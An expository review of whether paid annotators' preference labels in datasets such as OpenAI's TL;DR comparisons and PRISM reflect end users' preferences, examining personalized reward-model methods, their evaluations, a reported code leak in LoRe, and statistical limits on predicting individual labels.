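# Paid Annotators' Labels and End-User Preferences in Language Model Personalization

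## Annotators, end users and the labels they give

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. People, many of them paid annotators, compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to write the kind they pick. Some research on personalization tries to fit a model to each person separately, which requires records of who preferred what. The public datasets often used in this research come from paid annotation, and they link all the labels one person gave through an anonymous annotator ID. Researchers who train on these datasets treat each ID as a user with their own preferences. The labels under an ID may reflect the person's tastes and values, but also the guidelines they worked under, their rating habits, their tiredness, and the effects of pay and screening.

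*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two machine-written summaries that were hard to compare. They summarized a post on the discussion site Reddit by a bride-to-be who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law was coming along to help, and her bridal party was nearly impossible to get together. Summary A mentioned doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, while Summary B mentioned only the fear of crying and offending the mother-in-law. Of the seven annotators working for OpenAI who compared them, four chose A and three chose B. The comparison was hard because A is slightly wrong (she never wrote that she doubted whether to try on dresses), while B is accurate but misses most of the point. The annotators were paid by the hour to judge a stranger's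 post, and presumably none of them needed a summary of it.

Five years later, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tested a personalization method on the same collection of comparisons. They kept 40 of the worker IDs, split them into 20 "seen" and 20 "unseen" users, and titled the experiment "Summarization Task on Real Users".

### From a choice to a trained model

OpenAI collected the comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers sample two responses to one prompt, and an annotator chooses between them. The recorded choice is a preference label. The researchers use many of these labels to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people tend to choose. Then they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues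 subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the new model drifted far from the one they had started with, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. When they reduced the penalty far enough, annotators liked the summaries less even as the predicted scores rose.

The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

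P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the reward of response A. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

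Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a single reward model fitted this way to repeated choices on one pair predicts each response's share of the vote. For the wedding-dress summaries, the model would give the majority's choice a probability of 4/7, or 0.57, and a reward about 0.29 higher than the other summary's.

The 0.57 could mean that three of the seven people would always pick the accurate but narrow summary and the other four never would. It could also mean that all seven found the pair nearly a toss-up and might have answered differently at another time. The formula gives the same number in both cases. Ordinary RLHF can ignore the difference because it trains one model for everybody, but personalization can't. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues,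 2024) assumes "N human labelers (or users)" and gives each of them a separate reward function. If all seven people were wavering, this pair gives those separate functions nothing to learn.

Papers also differ in whose preferences they say they are modeling. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to predict which summary is better "as judged by our labelers", while Li and colleagues use the same formula as an assumption about "user preferences".

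### Tastes, values, idiosyncrasies and artifacts

A taste is what a person wants from a response for their own reasons, and it persists across settings. Someone who wants short answers both at work and at home has a taste for short answers. A value is a conviction about what is good or right, and people also apply their values to answers meant for others. For example, a person may believe that a model should never take sides on abortion, whoever is asking.

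"Idiosyncrasy" is a more modest word. It covers any regular difference between one annotator's labels and other people's labels on comparable items, whatever the cause. One possible cause is taste or value. Another is an artifact, a pattern in the labels that comes from the way someone collected them and not from what the person wants. (Slips that follow no pattern are just noise.)

Artifacts can be as specific to one annotator and as lasting as tastes, which makes them hard to spot. An annotator who misunderstood a guideline in the first week and was never corrected will keep misapplying it consistently. A model that takes the annotator's ID as input can learn this habit and predict the next label.

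Suppose an annotator consistently chooses summaries like A, which cover more but get a detail wrong. The annotator may prefer broad coverage and tolerate small errors, both at work and elsewhere. Or they may be following OpenAI's instructions, which list "essence" first among the criteria and accuracy third. A researcher may also have told them during training that they were too strict about details. The recorded label and annotator ID would be the same in all three cases.

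Anyone who equates an annotator's idiosyncrasy with an end user's preference claims that the annotator would lean the same way, for the same reason, when making their own request without instructions or pay. Nobody collected the label in that situation.

Many personalization papers could do nearly as well with the weaker claim that annotators differ from each other in roughly the way end users do. A method that handles differences among annotator IDs would then also handle differences among end users, even if it didn't please those particular annotators when they use a model at home. This claim is easier to believe, but it still needs evidence. If half of the regular differences among annotators came from how they read a guideline, the test would favor methods that are good at learning how people read guidelines, which end users don't have.

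### OpenAI's summary comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 still often relies on two older datasets with annotator IDs, one from 2020 and the other, PRISM, from 2023. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested a personalized reward model (one that also takes into account who is judging) on 40 annotators from the 2020 dataset and 1,287 from PRISM. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought 530 PRISM participants back after two years to judge models trained on the scores they had given the first time.

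The older dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put on summaries of their own posts. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. Their new procedure was meant to prevent a problem from an earlier project, in which annotators gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers did not rate highly.

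The researchers recruited annotators through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid annotators by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons each person finished. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on. They then received regular feedback and had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements. The team dismissed the lowest performers. Screening annotators this way removes, by design, some of the people whose judgment differs most from the researchers'.

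The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities nearer the top of the list mattered more, but there were no firm rules for weighing them against each other; annotators would learn that "through practice and feedback". For the wedding-dress pair, this ordering tends to favor A, but it doesn't determine by how much. Before seeing the post, annotators wrote down their interpretation of each summary. Then they rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

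The paper reports 64,832 comparisons, most of them labeled by only one person, although 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The released files contain more comparisons, presumably because OpenAI also released the ones it used for evaluation. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, count 92,900 examples in the training part and 86,100 in the other. They find 53 annotators in the first part, 63 in the second and 40 in both, which makes 76 in total. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) also gives 76. The 40 annotator IDs that Cai and colleagues used have about 3,750 labeled pairs each.

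Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement with ties excluded, so random choices would agree 50% of the time. On pairs of summaries from one of their models, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. By the project's own standard this was a success, since trained annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

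Mistakes alone could explain the remaining 28%, without any differences in personal taste. Suppose every comparison had one right answer and each annotator independently missed it one time in six. Two annotators would then agree when both were right (25 cases in 36) or both were wrong (1 in 36), which makes 72%. Under the same assumptions, the majority vote of three annotators would agree with an equally fallible researcher 78% of the time, and the measured figure was 77%. However, people who never made mistakes but wanted different things from summaries could produce exactly the same percentages. Agreement rates cannot distinguish mistakes from differences in taste when each person judges a pair only once.

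When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can correct an oversight or clarify a criterion more easily than it can change what someone likes, so the rise suggests that some of the disagreement came from error or unclear criteria. This is only weak evidence, because discussion can also make people defer to a colleague.

### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, sought out the disagreement that OpenAI's procedure had tried to reduce. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Two groups of 300 matched the UK and US censuses, respectively, on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants first filled in a survey about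 themselves, their values and how they thought a language model should behave.

Participants then talked to models in a setup much closer to ordinary use than OpenAI's. They wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participant. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, so a participant who scored carelessly could end up talking to a model they liked less. Nobody told the participants what a good response was. The dataset contains 68,371 scores from 8,011 conversations with 21 models. That is about 46 scores per person, far fewer than the thousands of labels behind a TL;DR annotator's ID.

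Leaving out the guidelines removes one source of artifacts but not others. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider takes more thought than a simple choice, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that scores are hard to compare between people. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes some annotators as squeezing their scores into a narrow band, some as spreading them out, and some as starting from a higher baseline. Two people can therefore rank four responses identically but give them very different scores.

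Some evidence does point to real differences between people. Kirk and colleagues looked at clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, and found that people's scores still diverged. Differences in topic therefore cannot explain all of the variation, though inattention and differences in how people use the rating scale could explain some of it. In the same study, what participants had called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response, which is harder to reconcile with stable tastes. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have obscured the connection.

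The study also shaped the conversations, although participants wrote their own prompts. It asked each participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial where they lived. It instructed the models to stay within 50 words. Kirk and colleagues list as a limitation that crowdworkers have "task-specific incentives" which "may not align with wider populations". A participant who asked about abortion because the study called for a controversial subject may have cared a good deal about the answer, but would not necessarily have asked a chatbot about it that day.

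## How personalization research turns a worker ID into a user

Personalization research keeps the annotator ID attached to every preference label, fits parameters specific to that ID, and then tests how well the resulting model predicts further labels from the same ID. PRISM records slider scores, so Li and colleagues first converted each conversation turn into a comparison between the response the participant chose and one they rejected.

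The reward model changes very little. The reward of response y to prompt x, r(x, y), becomes r(x, y, u), where u is the annotator ID, and the Bradley-Terry formula stays the same. The model can then rank two summaries in one order for annotator 12 and in the opposite order for annotator 31. The ID is an arbitrary code, so the model learns about annotator 12 only from the labels filed under that code.

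### Four ways to give an ID its own reward

The most direct method trains a separate reward model for each ID on only that person's labels. With unlimited labels this would be hard to beat, since nobody else's judgments get mixed in. But a PRISM participant gave only about 46 scores, and a network with billions of parameters can memorize those without learning anything general. The other approaches therefore share most of the model across annotators.

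Li and colleagues gave each ID a user embedding, a set of learned numbers placed before the prompt that the language model processes like a few extra words. The embedding e(u) is the sum of a part common to everybody, e(0), and a personal offset, o(u). Instead of training a separate reward model, they trained the language model itself by direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, a response's reward depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. Part of the training used each person's own embedding and part used only the common one, so that the model could still answer a newcomer who had no offset.

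In Park and colleagues' method, the network converts each response into a short list of numbers that is the same for every annotator, and each annotator has their own list of weights of the same length. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products gives the annotator's reward for that response. When individuals have too few labels, the researchers group them into clusters instead. Training assigns each annotator to the cluster whose reward model makes their recorded choices most probable, and fits each cluster's model to its members' labels. More clusters fit people more closely but leave fewer labels for each model, and this trade-off appears in the error guarantees that Park and colleagues prove.

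*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same multiplication a more psychological reading, in which each number in the shared description is a criterion that people use and each weight is how much one person cares about it. Suppose training had produced two such features, coverage and brevity. Summary A scores 3 on coverage and 1 on brevity, and Summary B scores 1 and 2. An annotator with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 3.5 and B a reward of 2, and picks A with a probability of 0.82. Another annotator, with weights of 0.2 and 1, gives them 1.6 and 2.2 and picks A with a probability of 0.35.

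In practice, the network learns the features as whatever numbers best predict the choices, and nobody names them. For a new person, the researchers freeze the features and fit only that person's weights, which took as few as 30 comparisons in their tests. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but needs fewer comparisons. Its program always selects the pair of responses whose outcome it can predict least well, and 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

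A weight summarizes a worker's past choices but not the reasons for them, so a high weight on coverage could mean that the worker likes thorough summaries or was following OpenAI's instructions.

### Tests on the TL;DR worker IDs

Park and colleagues tested their methods on the five annotators with the most comparisons in the training part of TL;DR. They reduced each annotator's data to match the least active of the five, leaving 5,373 comparisons per person for training and 1,238 for validation. The same five IDs appear in both sets, so the test measures how well a model predicts more labels from people it already has data on.

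The researchers compared a single reward model for all five people to two personalized versions, one with personal weights and one with two clusters. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, both personalized versions predicted the validation labels significantly better than the single model (p < 0.006). Personal weights worked less well when they froze the whole language model and fitted only the last layer.

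So these five IDs do seem to differ in some regular way, and the difference carries over to new pairs. The cause could be taste, or some workers may have applied OpenAI's criteria more strictly than others.

Shashidhar and colleagues included more people and got much weaker results. They learned an embedding for each of 21 TL;DR annotators, sorted the annotators into two groups by embedding similarity, and trained a reward model for each group. A single model for everyone predicted the annotator's choice 52.1% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two group models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. TL;DR annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, so the single model had learned very little even of the preferences they shared. An improvement of about one point over such a weak model is poor evidence that the annotators form distinct groups.

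Li and colleagues also used TL;DR, but their use of it is easy to misread because the preferences were simulated. They kept ten real worker IDs, along with posts and summaries that those annotators had seen, but replaced the annotators' choices with ones generated by a rule. The rule always chose the longer summary for seven of the IDs and the shorter one for the other three.

On held-out pairs, ordinary DPO matched the rule for the majority, seven of the IDs, 75% of the time on average, and the rule for the other three 25% of the time. User embeddings raised these averages to 89% and 94%. When the researchers then had the model write new summaries for the three IDs, it produced empty ones. They had predicted this because an empty summary is the shortest possible.

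As a check of the method this is a good result, since the model recovered a hidden rule from labels and IDs without a description of it. It has no bearing on the ten annotators' tastes, because their own choices played no part. (Presumably no real person who likes short summaries wants a blank page.)

### Stand-ins for the user

Testing a personalized model requires judging whether its new responses suit the person. For PRISM, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o make this judgment in the role of each participant. For each case, they gave it the participant's demographics, self-description and stated preferences, along with the participant's feedback on the conversation and ratings of other turns. Across 76 samples from 20 participants, GPT-4o favored the personalized models 62 to 66% of the time over an ordinary DPO model that also had the written information about each participant.

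Those figures count a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 participants were also missing from the training data. The model had no personal offset for them and used the common embedding instead, so any advantage there can't have come from their own labels. In a further test, the researchers removed the written information and relied on the embeddings alone. The win rate for the same 20 participants was then 51%, which is no sign of an advantage when ties count for both sides, but it was 65% on a larger sample of 256 turns from 70 participants.

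GPT-4o also chose the personalized models' responses over the ones the participants had chosen about 61% of the time. The personalized models are newer and may simply have written better answers than the models of 2023. But GPT-4o may also judge differently from the participants, and a test with GPT-4o as the only judge can't rule that out.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed simulated people at an earlier stage. Their method works on a grid with people as rows and pairs of responses as columns, and it learns the features from pairs that several people judged. PRISM has almost no such pairs, because participants wrote their own prompts and only the person who wrote a prompt scored the answers. The researchers filled the grid with labels from language models playing different people, 50 for each prompt. Their PRISM results are therefore mostly about these simulated people.

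They did run one small test with humans, in which 28 volunteers each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts they had not written. They used each volunteer's first 15 choices to fit that person's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval: 57 to 77%). This is better evidence than choices made by a role-playing model. However, the test didn't compare these answers with ones adapted to other volunteers, so part of the preference for them may come from changes that nearly everybody likes.

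*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, doesn't use users' choices at all. It starts from LaMP-QA, which pairs each user's question with a list of points that a good answer for that user should address. For each of 2,830 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to address the points and another meant to avoid them. The benchmark counts the first as the one the user prefers. Five annotators, not the users themselves, scored the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal points, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. The users never compared the two answers.

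The highest accuracy of any reward model in any subject area was 75.9%. Ma and colleagues read this as a sign that reward models struggle with personal preferences. But in the main test they withheld the user's history from the models, so the figure mostly shows how accurate a model can be without information about the person. They attribute the better-than-chance scores to overlap between what one user wants and what people want in general.

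Differences in general quality may have helped too, since the annotators gave the preferred answers average helpfulness scores of 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. The best-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the answers. Reward models with a personalization method did worse, at 49 to 68%, but these methods normally learn from several questions per user, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt them because the benchmark has only one.

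### Room for personalization

How much a method can gain also depends on how much people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets and calculates each dataset's "room for personalization". This is the gap between the accuracy of a single reward model that ignores who is judging and an upper limit set by each person's consistency, since no model can predict a label that someone gave by mistake or on a whim.

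The TL;DR users are the five annotators with the most labels, a selection that follows Park and colleagues, so the two studies probably use labels from mostly the same people. The other two datasets have no human users. In P-SOUPS, GPT-4 made the choices while following one of six instructions, which form three opposing pairs (about the level of expertise, for example). In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users.

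| Dataset | Who the "users" are | Items with any disagreement | Items where at least 30% dissent | Users' match with the majority vote | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 instructions to GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect |
| TL;DR | 5 annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |

The synthetic users are perfectly consistent by design. For TL;DR, Dong and colleagues entered a question mark for consistency, because measuring it requires the same person to judge the same pair twice. They suspect that human consistency doesn't exceed 90%, by analogy with the reliability of survey answers. They also cite older survey research in which people gave less stable answers about subjects they had no strong views on or stake in, and summaries of strangers' posts fit that description.

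How much personalization could add depends on the row's unknown entry, the annotators' consistency. A single model that predicted the majority vote perfectly would already match each of the five annotators 81 to 87% of the time. If their consistency were 90%, personalization could add between 3 and 9 percentage points. At 85%, it could add at most 4 points, and nothing for the annotator who agrees most with the majority.

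Disagreement in the TL;DR data can only appear on pairs that at least two of the five people judged. The 49% therefore describes those shared pairs, not the thousands that each person labeled alone.

The results closely matched the estimated room for personalization. On TL;DR, all the methods performed about equally well, including the single model without personalization, except for one that put three of the user's earlier choices into a language model's prompt. That method did badly on every dataset. On the synthetic data, the methods differed by as much as 36%. Separate reward models for each user did well there, and the user-embedding approach of Li and colleagues, adapted to reward models, beat them by up to 6%.

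Personal-LLM also contains a user who matches the majority only 33% of the time. The single model worked badly for this user, but a separate reward model worked well. No TL;DR annotator in the study disagrees with the majority nearly that often, which isn't surprising because OpenAI selected these annotators for agreement with its researchers.

Dong and colleagues also found that personalization can weaken a reward model's other abilities. They took a model that already did well at safety and reasoning and trained it further on one user's labels at a time. On the synthetic datasets, its scores in those two areas fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, those scores hardly changed, but neither did its accuracy at predicting the user's choices.

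A researcher who wants to show that a new method works has a strong incentive to use the synthetic data, because its users are designed to disagree with each other and never change their minds. The dataset with real annotators gives the methods little information for distinguishing one annotator from another.

### More labels or more people

TL;DR has fewer annotators than PRISM but more labels from each. Barreto and colleagues proved a result about which kind of dataset is better for serving people outside the training data. They start with a simple game in which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model that must choose without information about who is asking can please 51% of them, while a model that gets that information first can please everyone. The gain disappears if every user is undecided, as the seven annotators may have been about the wedding-dress summaries.

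Their theorem limits how far a model's average error on the training labels can lie from its average error across the whole population of users. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the limit is proportional to

√((W / n + B) / m),

where m is the number of raters and n the number of labels from each. W stands for how much the model's error varies from label to label within one rater, and B for how much its average error varies from one rater to another. More labels per rater shrink only W / n. The effect of B remains however many labels each person gives, and only more raters can reduce it.

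Suppose W is ten times B, and take Park and colleagues' five annotators with 5,373 labels each. Doubling the number of labels per annotator would lower the limit by less than 0.05%, while doubling the number of annotators would lower it by at least 29%. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when each label comes from a different rater. The end user still has to give a few labels so that the model can fit their weights. By this standard, PRISM is much better designed than TL;DR for learning how people differ.

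The proof assumes that the raters are a random sample of the users the model is meant for. Barreto and colleagues point out that raters may or may not be representative in practice. If the raters are paid annotators and the users are not, adding raters through the same screening process makes the estimate more accurate for annotators. It doesn't reduce any gap between annotators and end users, or the effect of any habits annotators have because of how a project trains and pays them.

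The experiments that accompany the theorem don't test this assumption, because they have no human raters. In the main experiments, artificial users like or dislike each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten choices from a new artificial user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices.

A later experiment, headed "Modelling groups of real users", uses reward models in place of people. The researchers reason that these models reflect the opinions of groups of people because they learned from human labels. They also kept only the items on which at least three models dissented. They conjecture that their method would have a larger advantage with real people, because a reward model averages away individual differences. That could be right, but a tired annotator may also answer inconsistently, while a reward model gives the same answer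 every time.

### Predicting choices with and without the ID

The simplest way to measure what an annotator ID contributes is to remove it. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) did this with a weighted-sum model in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each person's weights into a shared average and a personal deviation. After training, they set all the deviations to zero and measured accuracy again. They also predicted people's choices using the weights of another randomly chosen person, a comparison missing from the test with 28 volunteers.

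Eldagla and colleagues began from LoRe, the method that Bose and colleagues had tested on "real users", and found an error in its published code. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from punctuation alone. With the error, LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices. After the correction, it predicted about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model it was built on. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected their published figures.

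With the corrected data, the researchers tested the new model on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a larger collection of choices by participants in five countries. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy on that dataset by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as someone else's did.

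The shared weights, however, raised accuracy on Community Alignment by about three points over the general-purpose reward model, and the gain was just as large for people who had contributed no training data. Fitting personal deviations for 60 such people made predictions about one point worse with five comparisons per person, and never improved them, even with 50.

A null result like this could mean that the method is too weak to find personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with planted preferences. Among 60 artificial users with known likes and dislikes, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. The researchers also altered the PRISM data so that two groups of participants had opposite preferences on one dimension, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences with as little data per person as PRISM offers. It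 could still miss weaker differences, or ones that don't fit a weighted sum. Even among the artificial users, it matched only about half to the right set of preferences.

This doesn't contradict the gain that Park and colleagues found on TL;DR. Their five annotators each had about 24 times as many training comparisons as a typical participant here had in total, and a weak pattern that can't be detected in 225 choices may be detectable in 5,000. It is still odd that the participants who wrote their own prompts and had no guidelines showed no individual pattern that this method could use, while the annotators whom OpenAI had trained to judge alike showed one that Park and colleagues could detect.

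## What it proves that an annotator's labels can be predicted

Park and colleagues predicted the choices of five TL;DR annotators better when they fitted part of the model to each annotator's ID. Random errors can't explain a reliable gain, because a random error on one pair doesn't help predict the label on the next. The labels under each ID must therefore follow some regular pattern, which may or may not reflect the annotator's taste.

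### The parts of a label

In the Bradley-Terry formula, r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B. Several influences on one choice can then appear as terms of a sum. For annotator u in session s:

log-odds of A over B = Q + T(u) + G(u) + H(u) + S(u, s)

Q is the difference in quality by standards all the annotators share. T is the annotator's taste, including their values, and G is the effect of how they read the guidelines. H covers stable habits, such as favoring the response on the left, and S covers conditions during the session, such as tiredness. Each term is positive when it favors A, and its size depends on the pair. Random error, such as a misclick, is added to these terms.

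Suppose annotators on the whole lean slightly toward wedding-dress Summary B, the accurate but narrow one, so that Q is −0.2. One annotator's log-odds of picking A are 0.7, a 67% chance, so something personal has added 0.9. This annotator may have a taste for broad coverage (T = 0.9), or may give "essence" more weight than others do when reading the instructions (G = 0.9). It may even be that the annotator prefers accurate summaries (T = −0.5) but usually picks A because they believe OpenAI wants coverage (G = 1.4). In that case, a model that wrote broad summaries for this person at home would give them the opposite of what they like.

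A personalized reward model can't distinguish these cases, because the probability of each recorded choice depends only on the sum. The model can learn anything that stays constant for an annotator ID, and what it learns also helps it predict held-out labels, because the same person gave them under the same guidelines.

A reward model can't learn every annotator habit. If it scores each response separately and the software shuffles the sides, a tendency to pick the left response acts like random error, because the model has no information about where each response appeared. It can still learn a habit tied to the text, such as picking the longer response to save effort. Session effects tend to average out, unless an annotator always works late in the day, which makes the average effect of tiredness constant.

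An annotator's ID may also indicate which pairs that person saw. Stiennon and colleagues built their website so they could assign different comparisons to different annotators, and the summaries came from a changing set of models. Personal weights could therefore partly reflect the mix of summaries each annotator compared.

Annotators can also differ in care. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common model in which the reward difference is multiplied by a single "rationality" parameter for each annotator, so a careless annotator's choices are closer to random. If two annotators differ only in care, the same response is the likelier choice for both. Knowing an annotator's ID then improves the predicted probabilities but doesn't change which response the model predicts. It can raise accuracy only indirectly, by making it possible to give the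 careless annotator's labels less weight when estimating the shared rewards.

### Why more labels leave the question open

More labels from the same annotator wouldn't separate the terms either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into behavior and includes every bias and mistake. Even if an observer can predict the behavior perfectly, every possible reward function fits it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behavior.

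Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, for example that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and the planner acts against what the person wants. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language. Choosing between explanations requires assumptions beyond the behavior itself.

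Common sense rules out most of the absurd explanations, such as that annotators want the opposite of everything they pick. It doesn't help much to distinguish taste from guidelines, because both are ordinary reasons for a choice. Separating them requires outside information, such as labels from the same people under different guidelines, and the assumption that changing the guidelines doesn't change their taste.

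Ordinary reward modeling already assumes something about how annotators behave. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that if an annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, reward modeling recovers the annotator's "implicit preference distribution," in which a response with three times the weight of another wins 75% of comparisons between the two. They tested the result on an artificial annotator and recovered its two-peaked preference curve from about 33,000 comparisons. They warn that a wrong assumption about how annotators choose can produce a badly tuned model. Even when the assumption is right, the method recovers what the annotator tends to choose, whether the reason is taste or obedience.

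Choices don't show how strong a preference is either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response both an average reward and its own amount of noise, and proves that comparisons alone can't determine both. Doubling all the rewards and all the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so strong preferences with a lot of noise can look exactly like weak preferences with little noise. The paper proposes adding information about how likely each single response is to exceed two fixed levels of quality.

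### Random error and the best possible prediction

Suppose a person has a settled answer to every pair and gives it with probability p, which is at least 0.5. Otherwise they slip and give the other answer, and their slips are independent of each other. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) uses a model of this type, in which the chance of a mistake can depend on the pair. If p is the same for all pairs, two labels from one person on the same pair agree when both are settled answers or both are slips:

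retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.84, this gives 0.706 + 0.026, or 73%.

A model's best prediction for a new label is the person's settled answer, which is right with probability p. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most 84%, even with complete information about the person except when they will slip. It can score higher on a single test by luck, but with 1,238 validation labels per person, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, a model that always predicted the settled answer would usually score within two points of 84%.

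The limit is higher than the retest agreement because a prediction fails only if the person slips once, while a retest gives them two chances to slip. A model can thus predict a person's labels more accurately than the person repeats them. Dong and colleagues took people's consistency as the upper limit for personalization and guessed that it was at most 90%. If that figure means retest agreement, it is the lowest possible value of the limit. When p varies between pairs and a stands for the average retest agreement,

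a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If an annotator is certain about 80 pairs in 100 and chooses at random on the other 20, their retest agreement is 90%, and the limit on how accurately their labels can be predicted is also 90%. If they are instead equally likely to slip on every pair, the same retest agreement gives a limit of 95%. The room for personalization on TL;DR would then be about 8 to 14 points, rather than the 3 to 9 points at a limit of 90%.

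The retest formula also assumes that the settled answer stays the same between the two occasions. If it had changed on 10% of pairs, retest agreement would fall from 73% to 68% with no increase in slips. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012), a study of choices between risky options, assumes stable true preferences only within a block of trials and allows them to change between blocks. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) lets preferences drift over time, and *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) provides a program that estimates how much of the variation comes from changed preferences and how much from error.

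Calling what remains "error" also groups different cases together. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. The annotator may have a real but weak preference, which they consider defensible to train on. But the annotator may also have no preference, or the choice may depend on wording or the order of the responses, which a model shouldn't learn. A formula with a single error rate treats all of these cases alike.

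Estimating the limit from the labels themselves can be circular, so *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the limit from one and tests the model on the other. The limit applies only to the same kind of input and population of annotators, so a limit for paid annotators doesn't apply to end users. Under this procedure, a model score that exceeds the limit by more than the margin of error is a warning of a leak, a mismatch or a bad estimate of the limit.

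Such a check could have caught the formatting error in LoRe's code. An accuracy of 98% would be possible only if people gave the same answer at least 96% of the time when they judged a pair again.

### Identical tastes and the TL;DR figures

Suppose that all TL;DR annotators have identical tastes and read the guidelines identically, but each independently errs on 16% of pairs. Two of them agree on 73% of pairs, by the same calculation as for retest agreement. All five in Dong and colleagues' analysis agree on 0.84⁵ + 0.16⁵ of pairs, or 42%. They split four to one on 40% and three to two on 18%, so there is some disagreement on 58% of pairs. On average, an annotator matches the majority vote on 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.6 of pairs, or about 85%.

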